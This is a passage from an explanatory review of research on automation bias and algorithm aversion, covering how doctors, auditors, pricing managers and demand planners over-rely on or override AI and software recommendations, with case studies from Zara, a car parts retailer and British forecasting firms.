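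Much of the gap between these percentages and the pathologists' 7% comes from the different denominators. Measured against all 40 of the later mammograms, the wrong suggestions caused errors in about 18% of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings and about 11% of the very experienced radiologists' ratings. These figures probably still overstate the harm, because the comparison is with radiologists who had correct advice rather than none, so part of the fall in accuracy comes from losing good advice.

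An earlier study of liver cancer, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, does report unaided accuracy. On the harder cases, pathologists were right 76% of the time alone, 95% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. On the easier cases, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. The AI's mistakes therefore seem to have lowered accuracy more on the cases pathologists found harder to judge alone. Some of the drop may have occurred because the images that misled the AI were also unusually hard for people.

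Other studies have found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The guide also warns that nobody has run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound scanning. The findings may not apply to other kinds of medical imaging, so businesses should be at least as careful about applying them to sales forecasts.

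### Doctors who consult chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, present their advice differently, in fluent and confident explanations that may make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this is plausible, but none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias in doctors diagnosing with ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. Some received recommendations that contained errors, and others received error-free ones. Because the groups were randomised, a difference in their diagnoses can be attributed to the errors. But both groups received recommendations,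 as in the mammogram experiment, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without advice.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomised trial showed significant automation bias when they diagnosed with ChatGPT-4o, an advanced language model, even when it was wrong. The trial was designed to test doctors who already had training, which many organisations treat as their main protection against this bias.

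A trial in real clinics found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. If doctors had been adopting the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed, but an analysis could barely do better than chance at telling them apart. History-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor who accepted an occasional wrong assessment would hardly change the overall pattern, and the researchers did not plant errors to see whether anyone caught them.

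### Doctors who ignore good advice

Goddard notes that clinical researchers had long paid far more deliberate attention to doctors ignoring decision support than to doctors relying on it too much.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that advice from a strong model may go largely unused. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

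The trial doesn't prove that the physicians under-relied on the model, because a physician who never gave it the full case had no good advice to reject. Some of the model's lead may also have come from the scoring, which rewarded listing factors for and against each diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. A model can do that without getting tired. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work that suggests larger benefits when doctors also learn how to use AI. Those larger benefits would fit the idea that some physicians in the first trial didn't know how to get good advice from the model.

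The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment did see the AI's estimate every time, and they too seemed reluctant to accept an estimate that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was correct. Rosbach and colleagues doubt that automation bias was the main bias in their study.

Doctors can rely on AI too much and too little at once because the two errors occur on different cases. On average, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Suppose a pathologist estimates 20% tumour cells in each of two images, the AI estimates 40% for both, and the pathologist settles on 30%. If the first image contains 40%, the pathologist has trusted the AI too little and is 10 points too low. If the second contains 20%, the pathologist has trusted it too much, is 10 points too high and has crossed the 25% line. Telling this pathologist to be more sceptical would improve the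 second estimate but worsen the first. To improve both, the pathologist needs to know on which image the AI is more accurate. The pathologists in the study had only a limited ability to do this. They moved less towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it.

The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in general, which protects them when it is wrong but may also lead them to ignore good advice. How the advice is delivered may matter too. The radiologists saw a suggested rating with every mammogram, while the physicians with GPT-4 had to ask for advice, and it is easier to accept an answer already on the screen than to seek one out.

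### Confirmed diagnoses and reread cases

These measures require a known right answer, and in medicine there often is one. A biopsy can confirm or refute what a radiologist suspected on a mammogram. The tissue images in Rosbach's experiment came from public collections in which people had labelled individual cells, and at least one expert pathologist had reportedly checked the labels. Such answers are still partly expert opinion, but they exist before the experiment starts and don't depend on what the participants decide.

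Most business decisions can't be checked against a known answer in this way. A lender can find out whether an approved borrower repaid, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. An employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. If a company follows its software's advice and closes a shop, nobody can observe how the shop would have done the following year. In each case the decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right, whereas a tumour is there whether or not the pathologist recognises it.

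Medical cases also stay the same when they are judged again. Twenty-eight experts could judge the same 20 images, then judge them again two weeks later with AI, and a researcher could repeat the test next year with a better system. A company can show an old loan application or CV to ten employees and compare their answers, which would at least show how much a recommendation sways them. It can't do this with a negotiation, or with a price set in a market that has since changed.

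## Has business research studied the same thing under other names?

Reviews of automation bias make business look little studied. Goddard's list of studies has no category for it, and a more recent review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), adds only a little. It covers 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025. Its table lists 11 in healthcare, six in defence, four in general decision-making, and three each in finance and public administration. Human resources and mental healthcare have two each, two studies mix several fields, and education and nutrition have one each.

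Five of the review's 35 studies, those on finance and human resources, concern decisions a company might make. Keding and Meissner studied 150 senior executives choosing research and development investments with AI advice. Dikmen and Burns had 40 university students evaluate loans, and Klingbeil and colleagues had 319 people play an economic game about whether to cooperate with a partner. The other two, with 93 and 1,403 participants, were about choosing job candidates. Together the five had 2,005 of the review's 19,774 participants, about a tenth, most of them in the larger hiring study.

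Two of the results resemble findings from aviation and medicine. The executives made better decisions with the advice and felt more confident, but they overestimated how reliable the AI was. In the economic game, people relied more on advice labelled as coming from AI, even when it contradicted other information they had. No study in the review covers auditing, pricing, demand forecasting or stock control.

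Part of the shortage comes from how Romeo and Conti searched. They looked for papers containing "automation bias", "over-reliance" or "cognitive bias" together with a phrase such as "AI-assisted" or "human-AI team", and left out conference papers, dissertations and anything from before 2015. These limits are reasonable for a review of modern AI, but they exclude the many papers that accounting researchers wrote in the 1990s about accountants who follow a "decision aid".

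Researchers who study pricing and stock control use yet another set of terms. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes managers' "adherence" to a system's recommendations and their "deviation" from them. These terms suit a company that has bought a good tool and wants staff to use it. They make rejected advice the natural thing to investigate, and a manager who follows a bad recommendation does not count as deviating.

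### Auditors and "decision aids"

In accounting, a decision aid can be anything from a printed checklist to an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists to the facts of a case. One early use was in auditing banks. A bank has to set money aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay, and its auditor has to judge whether the amount is large enough. Kelly, Ribar and Willingham (1986), in *Interim report on the development of an expert system*, described a program being built to help auditors with this judgement.

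Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors’ reliance on expert system output*, tested how auditors used expert system output when evaluating loan-loss reserves. The auditors relied on it too much, and more on negative output (presumably meaning unfavourable to the bank) than on positive output.

Swinney's explanation is that auditors have to justify their judgements to others in the firm, so they look for an answer those people will accept. Output based on expert knowledge is easy to defend, and a negative verdict is easier still because accounting firms are cautious. This complicates the idea that accountability protects against automation bias. Skitka's students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, but an auditor who answers to a firm that trusts the system may find it safest to agree with the system. The result for negative output fits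 this explanation, but auditors who thought missing a bad loan was the worse mistake would behave the same way.

Around the same time, Jaap Dijkstra gave 71 people an expert system whose advice was wrong (*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, 1999). Thirty-six of them agreed with the advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the others, thought the cases were easier and remembered less about them afterwards. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system.

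The memory result is the most useful part because a recall test, unlike the interviews with Mosier's pilots, doesn't rely on people to report how careful they were. It supports Skitka's view that most people who follow a wrong computer haven't checked its advice. But Dijkstra grouped participants by their behavior, not at random, so the result can't show that lack of effort caused them to agree with the computer. People who found the advice convincing may have seen no reason to read further.

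An earlier experiment from the same group, *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), suggests why the system seemed trustworthy. Its 84 participants rated expert systems as more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite both experiments as evidence that people tend to prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's even when the algorithm is wrong. Their claim combines two separate findings, because the 1998 experiment measured what people believed about the adviser and the 1999 one measured how often they agreed with wrong advice.

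Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, came even closer to the psychologists' idea of automation bias. They asked whether a structured aid can encourage people to rely on it even when they know it omits relevant features of the situation. Relying on the aid anyway is a failure to use available information, because knowing what it omits is a reason to look further. They also asked whether inexperienced staff learn less about a task when they work through such an aid mechanically. This matters to accounting firms because junior staff learn mostly on the job.

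Accounting researchers were therefore asking the same questions as the aviation psychologists in the same decade. Their work is harder to use to measure the bias. Dijkstra divided people into those who always agreed with the system and those who sometimes didn't, which gives no error rate for people working without it. As the 100-decision example showed, some people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

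### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which sets out when a professional will rely on a system and what happens to their decisions when they do. In the 1980s the large professional firms had expected expert systems to cut labour costs and spread scarce expertise, but about a decade later they had all but given up on developing them. Arnold and Sutton were trying to explain why.

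*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and revises the original theory. Reliance on a system depends on the user's experience with the task, the task's complexity, the user's familiarity with the system, and how closely the system's reasoning resembles an expert's. Beginners rely on the system heavily, and do so less as they gain experience. Experienced people use it mainly for hard problems, and then only if they know the system and it seems to reason the way they would.

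Suppose an accounting firm has a program that grades commercial loans. A trainee uses its grade for every loan. A partner with 20 years' experience ignores it for an ordinary mortgage but consults it about a loan secured on a half-built hotel, as long as the program uses the information the partner would use. Otherwise, the partner stops using it. On this account, inexperienced users were the most willing to rely on the old expert systems and the least able to use them safely.

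According to the theory, relying on a system is dangerous when the user has much less expertise than is built into it. A trainee may choose or enter the wrong information and then lack the knowledge to see that the result is unreasonable. Relying on the system should improve decisions when user and system are well matched. Arnold and Sutton also predict that, over the years, people who depend on such systems will lose their skills and a profession that depends on them will stop advancing.

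Automation bias and technology dominance overlap but are not the same. Automation bias requires some means of checking the advice, which a trainee who can't judge a loan grade may lack. The theory of technology dominance covers over-reliance in general, including over-reliance caused by ignorance. The distinction matters to an employer because reminding trainees to check the program's grades achieves little if they don't know what a reasonable grade looks like.

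Sutton and colleagues call the two lines of research parallel, and several of the accounting experiments would fit easily into a review of automation bias:

- In tax work, novices made harmful decisions in response to certain prompts from the software, while more experienced people considered the same prompts without overreacting.
- Among insolvency practitioners, who deal with bankrupt companies, an expert system made novices' decisions more biased. Experienced practitioners used its advice to reduce their usual biases.
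- In a 2011 study by Seow, people assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and error. Some had to answer the system's questions about a fixed list of controls, while others saw a similar list but wrote down strengths and weaknesses freely. Those who had to follow the list were much more likely to miss weaknesses that it didn't mention.

The people in Seow's study made omission errors even though the system never malfunctioned, because they treated its list as complete. A sales dashboard with 12 indicators poses the same risk every day, because a manager may miss a problem that none of the 12 shows. Novices prefer systems that lead them through a task step by step, which is inconvenient for designers. In one large audit firm that had introduced such a system, junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could finish tasks so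 easily.

Some evidence also supports the prediction about lost skills. One company introduced a system for a corporate tax planning task and withdrew it a few years later, and the staff who used to do the task could no longer do it on their own. This is a single case, but it matters because a manager who has lost the skill also can't check the system's output.

It is harder to judge how well the theory as a whole has held up. According to Sutton and colleagues, only one experiment has tested all four conditions for reliance together, and another, with doctors, tested at least three. Both supported the theory, though neither could test familiarity because every participant claimed to know the system well. The doctors abandoned their own correct diagnosis in 5.2% of cases when the system did not offer it as an option, slightly below the range Goddard's review found in earlier studies.

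Sutton and colleagues also cite a dissertation by Williams, based on a company's own records, as strong support for every condition, but the evidence is less clear. Sutton and colleagues describe more than 100,000 credit risk assessments, while the dissertation's abstract mentions a little over 4,900 transactions. The data also contained no measure of task complexity, so the dissertation used the number of pieces of information in the scoring formula instead.

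Two of the three people who wrote the 2022 article also created the theory, which is a reason to read their summary with some care. They concede that recent results for experienced users are "more questionable", which they attribute to the systems in those studies not allowing real collaboration. That may be right, but unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as collaboration, the same explanation can be used to dismiss almost any result that contradicts the theory.

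Evidence from other fields only partly supports the idea that experience protects people. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, but experienced pilots in Mosier's simulator study missed more unannounced failures than inexperienced ones. Romeo and Conti suggest that knowledge of the task and knowledge of AI are both involved. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which 9,000 people classified aircraft. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it about the right amount. A finance director with 25 years' experience and an afternoon's training in AI could therefore be an expert at the task but know just enough about AI to rely on it too much.

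### Auditors who discount their firm's AI

Recent experiments with auditors point the opposite way from Swinney's. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors gave less weight to evidence contradicting a client when it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

A 2019 working paper by the same team, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the design. The participants were 170 senior staff at the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each took charge of an imaginary bank audit and again judged whether the bank had set aside enough for bad loans. The audit firm's own analysis suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices, and its managers preferred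 not to change the figure. The participants then proposed an adjustment.

All of them saw the same analysis. Half were told that it came from the firm's valuation specialists and half that it came from its AI system, which the case described as equally accurate and equally approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank had arrived at its figures. In one version it had applied market data in a uniform way, and in the other it had relied on the judgement of its loan officers. These are the average adjustments, presumably in millions of dollars:

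| How the bank made its estimate | Analysis from human specialists | Analysis from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform method using market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Judgement of loan officers | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank had used a uniform method, auditors given the AI's analysis proposed an adjustment 43% smaller than those given the specialists' analysis. When it had relied on its loan officers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

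The table gives a rough weight of advice if the bank's own figure is the starting point and the $28 million is the advice. When the bank used the uniform method, the auditors gave the human specialists a weight of about 0.71 and the AI about 0.40. They rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was uniform, whether human specialists or AI had done their own firm's analysis. But this higher rating led them to ask for less mainly when the analysis came from AI.

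These auditors moved away from their firm's algorithm and towards a client bank's figure that looked rigorous because it came from applying a formula to market data, so they were hardly rejecting calculation in favour of human judgement. They had been told that the formula left out the least favourable index. Their decision could reflect aversion to the firm's AI or too much respect for the bank's method, and the numbers are consistent with both.

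The pattern in the table is also somewhat fragile. The team removed 29 of its 199 complete responses because the participants had wrongly answered questions about which version of the case they had read. With everyone included, the AI label's larger effect against a uniform method was no longer statistically significant. The published article keeps the main finding and reports it as strongest when the client's inputs were relatively objective. Only 4% of participants had ever used AI on an audit, so they were reacting more to the idea of an AI system than to experience with one.

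### Too much reliance or too little?

Swinney and Commerford's team studied the same judgement but measured different things, which is why their findings seem to contradict each other. Commerford's team compared reliance on AI with reliance on human specialists, and nobody knows what the right adjustment was. An auditor can trust AI less than a human specialist and still trust it too much, or trust both too little. Regulators have criticised auditors for giving too little weight to human specialists, as the 2019 working paper notes, but also worry that auditors will rely too much on advanced technology.

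The AI in that experiment also gave advice that the auditors had good reason to take, since the bank had picked indices that suited the bank. An experiment of this kind can reveal under-reliance. Testing whether auditors would accept a bad analysis from the same system would require giving them one, along with evidence that it was bad, as the aviation researchers did with the engine fire and Dijkstra did with his expert system.

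Researchers also disagree about whether the older accounting research applies to AI. According to the 2019 working paper, it doesn't, because an aid such as a checklist helps auditors make a judgement, while an AI system produces audit evidence by simulating one. Sutton and colleagues regard much of the recent work on algorithm aversion as "old wine in new bottles", and argue that today's systems have the same purpose as the expert systems of the 1980s, which was to distribute scarce expertise. The working paper's objection is convincing for checklists but much weaker for the system in Swinney's study, which, like the imaginary AI, offered auditors a view on loan-loss reserves.

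The difference may lie in who disagrees with the computer. In the newer experiment, the client defended a specific figure with a respectable method. Commerford has since looked at how the firm's own side presents its evidence. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) predicted that auditors would favour human specialists over systems when the explanation was less specific, because they would think about it less and rely on who had produced it. Dijkstra proposed the same mechanism for people who trusted a computer without reading its advice, though they favoured the machine. People who don't examine an argument judge it by its source, so whether they accept a machine's advice depends on what they already think of machines.

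A firm can partly control this kind of reputation. Gies College of Business (2025) reported a study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, both members of the earlier team, which found that how a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt influences how much people trust and rely on it. A firm could therefore increase or reduce its staff's reliance on a tool by changing how it describes the tool, but it would first need to know whether they were relying on it too much or too little.

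### What the profession's rules say

Auditors are unusual among business professions in that their rules mention automation bias by name. The international standard on managing the quality of an audit, ISA 220 (Revised), lists it among the unconscious biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism, and describes it as a tendency to favour the output of automated systems even when human reasoning or contradictory information raises doubts about it. The international ethics code for accountants uses almost the same description. Both treat the bias as something to be aware of but set no test for detecting it. Neither has a matching entry for algorithm aversion, the problem Commerford's team found.

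In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve and use automated tools. The regulator found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Counting how many audit teams use a tool would not measure this effect, because a team can use a tool every day and still accept its mistakes.

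## Do managers follow pricing, forecasting and stock recommendations too much or too little?

Retailers and manufacturers can monitor how their tools are used more easily than audit firms can. Pricing and forecasting software usually stores each recommendation alongside what the manager did with it, and forecasts can be checked against actual sales a few weeks later. Researchers who analyse these records mostly find that managers under-rely on the tools, changing recommendations they would have done better to accept.

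Part of this pattern may arise because a changed price is easier to spot in company logs than a bad recommendation that a manager accepted.

### Clearance prices at Zara

The Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices, usually every week, and may have to set hundreds. Prices can only fall, and products that started at the same price must keep matching prices. Once a manager gives two of these groups the same price, their prices can't differ again.

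Managers used to work from a weekly report that showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current selling rate. For example, 600 shirts selling at 100 a week would last six weeks. If the stock would outlast the sale, the manager usually cut the price. Managers also cut prices to merge two groups, which left fewer prices to set.

Both habits help to sell off the stock, but they don't maximise revenue. For example, selling 80 of 100 coats at €50 brings in €4,000, while selling all 100 at €35 brings in €3,500.

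In 2008, Zara adopted a system that forecast demand and recommended the price for each group that would bring in the most revenue. Managers could overrule a recommendation, and the system would then recalculate its revenue forecast. In a pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to, but they followed them much less than expected.

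Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed the winter 2010 sale, when Zara operated in 56 countries. In 34 of them, Zara owned most or all of the stores. Its managers set prices for these countries together at headquarters in Spain, and they had to use the system but could override it. In the other 22 countries, franchise companies ran the stores and could ignore the system.

| | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
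|---|---|---|
| Manager followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra week the stock would last | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra price to set in a product range | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

Often the system recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, while managers' median cut was about 20%.

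Managers overrode the system more often, and by larger amounts, when stock was selling slowly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers were still trying to clear stock, partly because the new screen copied the old report and still showed stock and speed of sale. Unsold stock is also easier to notice than revenue lost by lowering a price.

In countries with Zara's own stores, managers with more prices to set overrode the system more and made larger changes. When they departed from its advice, they also tended to leave fewer separate prices than it recommended, as they had before. Franchise managers with more prices to set tended to accept more recommendations. One possible explanation is that managers at headquarters worked alongside their peers and wanted to prove themselves, whereas franchise managers did not have peers watching and were more comfortable leaving the work to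 the system.

The franchise managers' behaviour is the only pattern in the Zara data that resembles automation bias, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call it weak. Each extra price made an override only 1.5 percentage points less likely, from an average of 53.6%, and did not significantly change the size of the overrides. The pattern isn't evidence of over-reliance, because nobody knows whether the recommendations these managers accepted were bad.

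### Two changes to the screen

Zara then changed the display twice to draw managers' attention to revenue. In 2011, it added a score that showed clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. A product range worth €1 million at full price that had brought in €550,000 would score 55. The score had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers followed the system.

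In 2012, Zara began showing managers their own score for the same products in the same week of the previous year. This gave them a comparison, without which a score of 55 means little. Franchise managers had followed 46.4% of recommendations in 2010. After the change, their rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores. The algorithm stayed the same, and managers could still override it as before.

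The increase was largest, at 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least. The quarter who had followed it most became 4.7 points less likely to follow it. Some of this narrowing could be due to chance, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. That would not explain the rise in the overall average.

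The 9.5-point estimate lacks a randomly chosen comparison group because Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once. The comparison was with managers of Zara's own stores, who had suggested improvements to the screen. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, these managers were already taking the revenue score into account before it appeared. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think they may therefore have underestimated the effect, and they describe the result as preliminary.

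The study also can't show what any single override cost, because nobody knows what a shirt would have earned at the recommended price. The evidence against the managers' overrides comes from the pilot and from how closely their changes followed the old routine. The 61% and 46.4% figures overstate how much the managers relied on the system, because some of them would have chosen the same price anyway, especially when the recommendation was to change nothing.

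Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a case similar to Zara's at a consumer electronics company, where experts were overriding more than 80% of a stock system's recommendations a year after the company introduced it.

### What overrides cost a car parts retailer

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a randomised experiment in which a retailer of replacement car parts measured the cost of overriding its software. The software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the company's merchants, who manage the product range, could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

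The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but the effect depended on the product's age. Overrides raised profits on products with growing sales and lowered them on products with stable or declining sales. In most of Kesavan and Kushwaha's supplementary analyses, the gain on a growing product was about two to four times the loss on an older one, per product and store. Overrides still reduced profits overall, so older products must have made up most of what the software flagged.

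A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that thousands of cars of a certain model are about to reach the age at which that part wears out. For an older part, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows, so keeping it in stock may be little more than reluctance to let it go.

The random choice of stores makes this stronger evidence than the Zara study, but it only covers one kind of error. When a merchant agreed to remove a product, both sets of stores removed it and their profits were the same. The experiment therefore can't show whether merchants sometimes accepted removals they should have stopped.

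### Planners who adjust forecasts

In most companies that make or distribute goods, software forecasts demand and employees called demand planners then adjust the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, the planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

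An adjustment improves a forecast only if it is in the right direction and smaller than twice the forecast's error. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units and the planner raises this to 650. If the company sells 640, the planner has cut the error from 40 units to 10. If it sells 580, the planner has increased the error from 20 units to 70.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail about the four companies, all based in Britain. Planners adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. In the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

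If these planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, their adjustments would have reduced the error by more than 20 points. More than a third of their upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage when they talk up a coming promotion. Large adjustments do better because they take nerve, so planners are likely to make them only when they have good information. Planners seemed to make many of the small ones to show that they were doing their job.

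The planners therefore relied on the software too little when they raised its forecasts, but their downward changes were often useful. A company that told its planners simply to trust the software would lose those useful changes.

At the fourth company, the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales, so they often intended the figure to be above actual sales. An outsider could easily misjudge such an override. The planners still called these figures forecasts, which could mislead any colleague who used them.

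Fildes and Goodwin also report a consultant's observation that people in review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts, then tire and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. This resembles the behaviour of franchise managers at Zara, and it is a plausible way for automation bias to arise in a company that otherwise adjusts forecasts too much. But it is only an anecdote, and the late forecasts may have been good enough to leave alone.

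*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reanalysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward ones usually improved it.

### Forecasts made by AI

The four British companies used statistical software, and a better algorithm might leave planners with less to correct. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied how planners adjust demand forecasts made by AI. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account by KLU, the university where Hoberg works, the data covered 30 million forecasts from a major European retailer, each for one product in one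 store on one day. Khosrowabadi advises companies to help planners decide when to intervene and when to leave the system alone and do other work. Planners' time is also limited, and no team could carefully review more than a small share of 30 million forecasts.

Some companies have a supervisor choose between the AI's forecast and the planner's revised version. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) tested this arrangement in two experiments. In the first, they told supervisors how often planners' changes improved forecasts overall, but the supervisors' choices still showed an optimism bias. Adding a supervisor doesn't remove this bias if the supervisor shares the planner's optimism. Similarly, in Skitka's cockpit study, a second student missed the same events as the first.

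### When the manager knows something the model doesn't

Companies have good reason to keep a person in charge, because a person would override prices that are obviously wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and a 2014 fault that cut the prices of thousands of products to a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

More often, the manager has private information, meaning relevant facts that aren't in the model's data. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* mentions supplier strikes, weather events and competitors with supply problems. A system may also be optimizing for the wrong goal. For example, it might recommend large Saturday deliveries because its calculations leave out the cost of unpacking them while the shop is full. A store manager who moves the order to Tuesday is correcting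 the model. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several studies, including one of hydropower, in which developers improved an algorithm after learning why users departed from its recommendations.

Private information helps only if the manager judges its effect correctly. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units and a strike at a competitor will raise sales to 1,200. A planner who knows about the strike and raises the forecast to 1,500 is wrong by 300 units instead of 200. The planner also has to know what the model already includes. If the model already allows for a promotion, raising the forecast because of the promotion counts it twice.

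People are also good at finding reasons for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin retell Nassim Taleb's story about the day in December 2003 when news broke that American forces had captured Saddam Hussein. Bloomberg's news channel said US Treasury bonds had risen because of the capture, then gave the same reason when they fell half an hour later. A planner who can explain every bump in a sales chart will seem to have private information. In their 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and his colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond more to irrelevant or less useful cues.

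FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* suggests that a manager's knowledge is likely to be useful when uncertainty is high or there is little historical data, because predictive models do poorly in those cases and are slow to reflect change. The car parts experiment supports the point about historical data, but the point about uncertainty is more doubtful. In a retail field experiment, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that people improved AI forecasts most when the forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. A volatile market makes the model less accurate without giving the manager better information.

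### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

None of these field studies proves that managers dislike algorithms simply because they are algorithms. Testing that would require comparing how managers respond to the same recommendation when it is attributed to an algorithm and when it is attributed to a person, as Commerford's team did with auditors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides at Zara mainly to managers' attachment to an old routine, which might lead them to reject a human consultant's prices too.

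Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name. In some of them, participants and a statistical model used the same data to predict how well MBA applicants would do on the course. Only some participants first saw the model's predictions and the actual results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

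People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The model made fewer mistakes overall, so this reaction cost them money.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or how high a song would rank in the charts, and could revise them after receiving advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants relied on it more when told it came from an algorithm.

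The results are compatible because the people who turned away from the model in the 2015 experiments had watched it make mistakes, while Logg's participants received advice without first seeing how often it was wrong. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Experienced professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than members of the public did and were less accurate as a result.

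Managers who set prices or forecast demand usually work in conditions that favour aversion to a system's advice. They make these decisions for a living, see the system's errors in the next sales report, and have to give up their own judgement to accept its recommendation. This explanation fits the field data fairly well. It also suggests that aversion may be less common among recruiters and lenders, who rarely learn how the people they turned down would have done and so see fewer of a score's mistakes.

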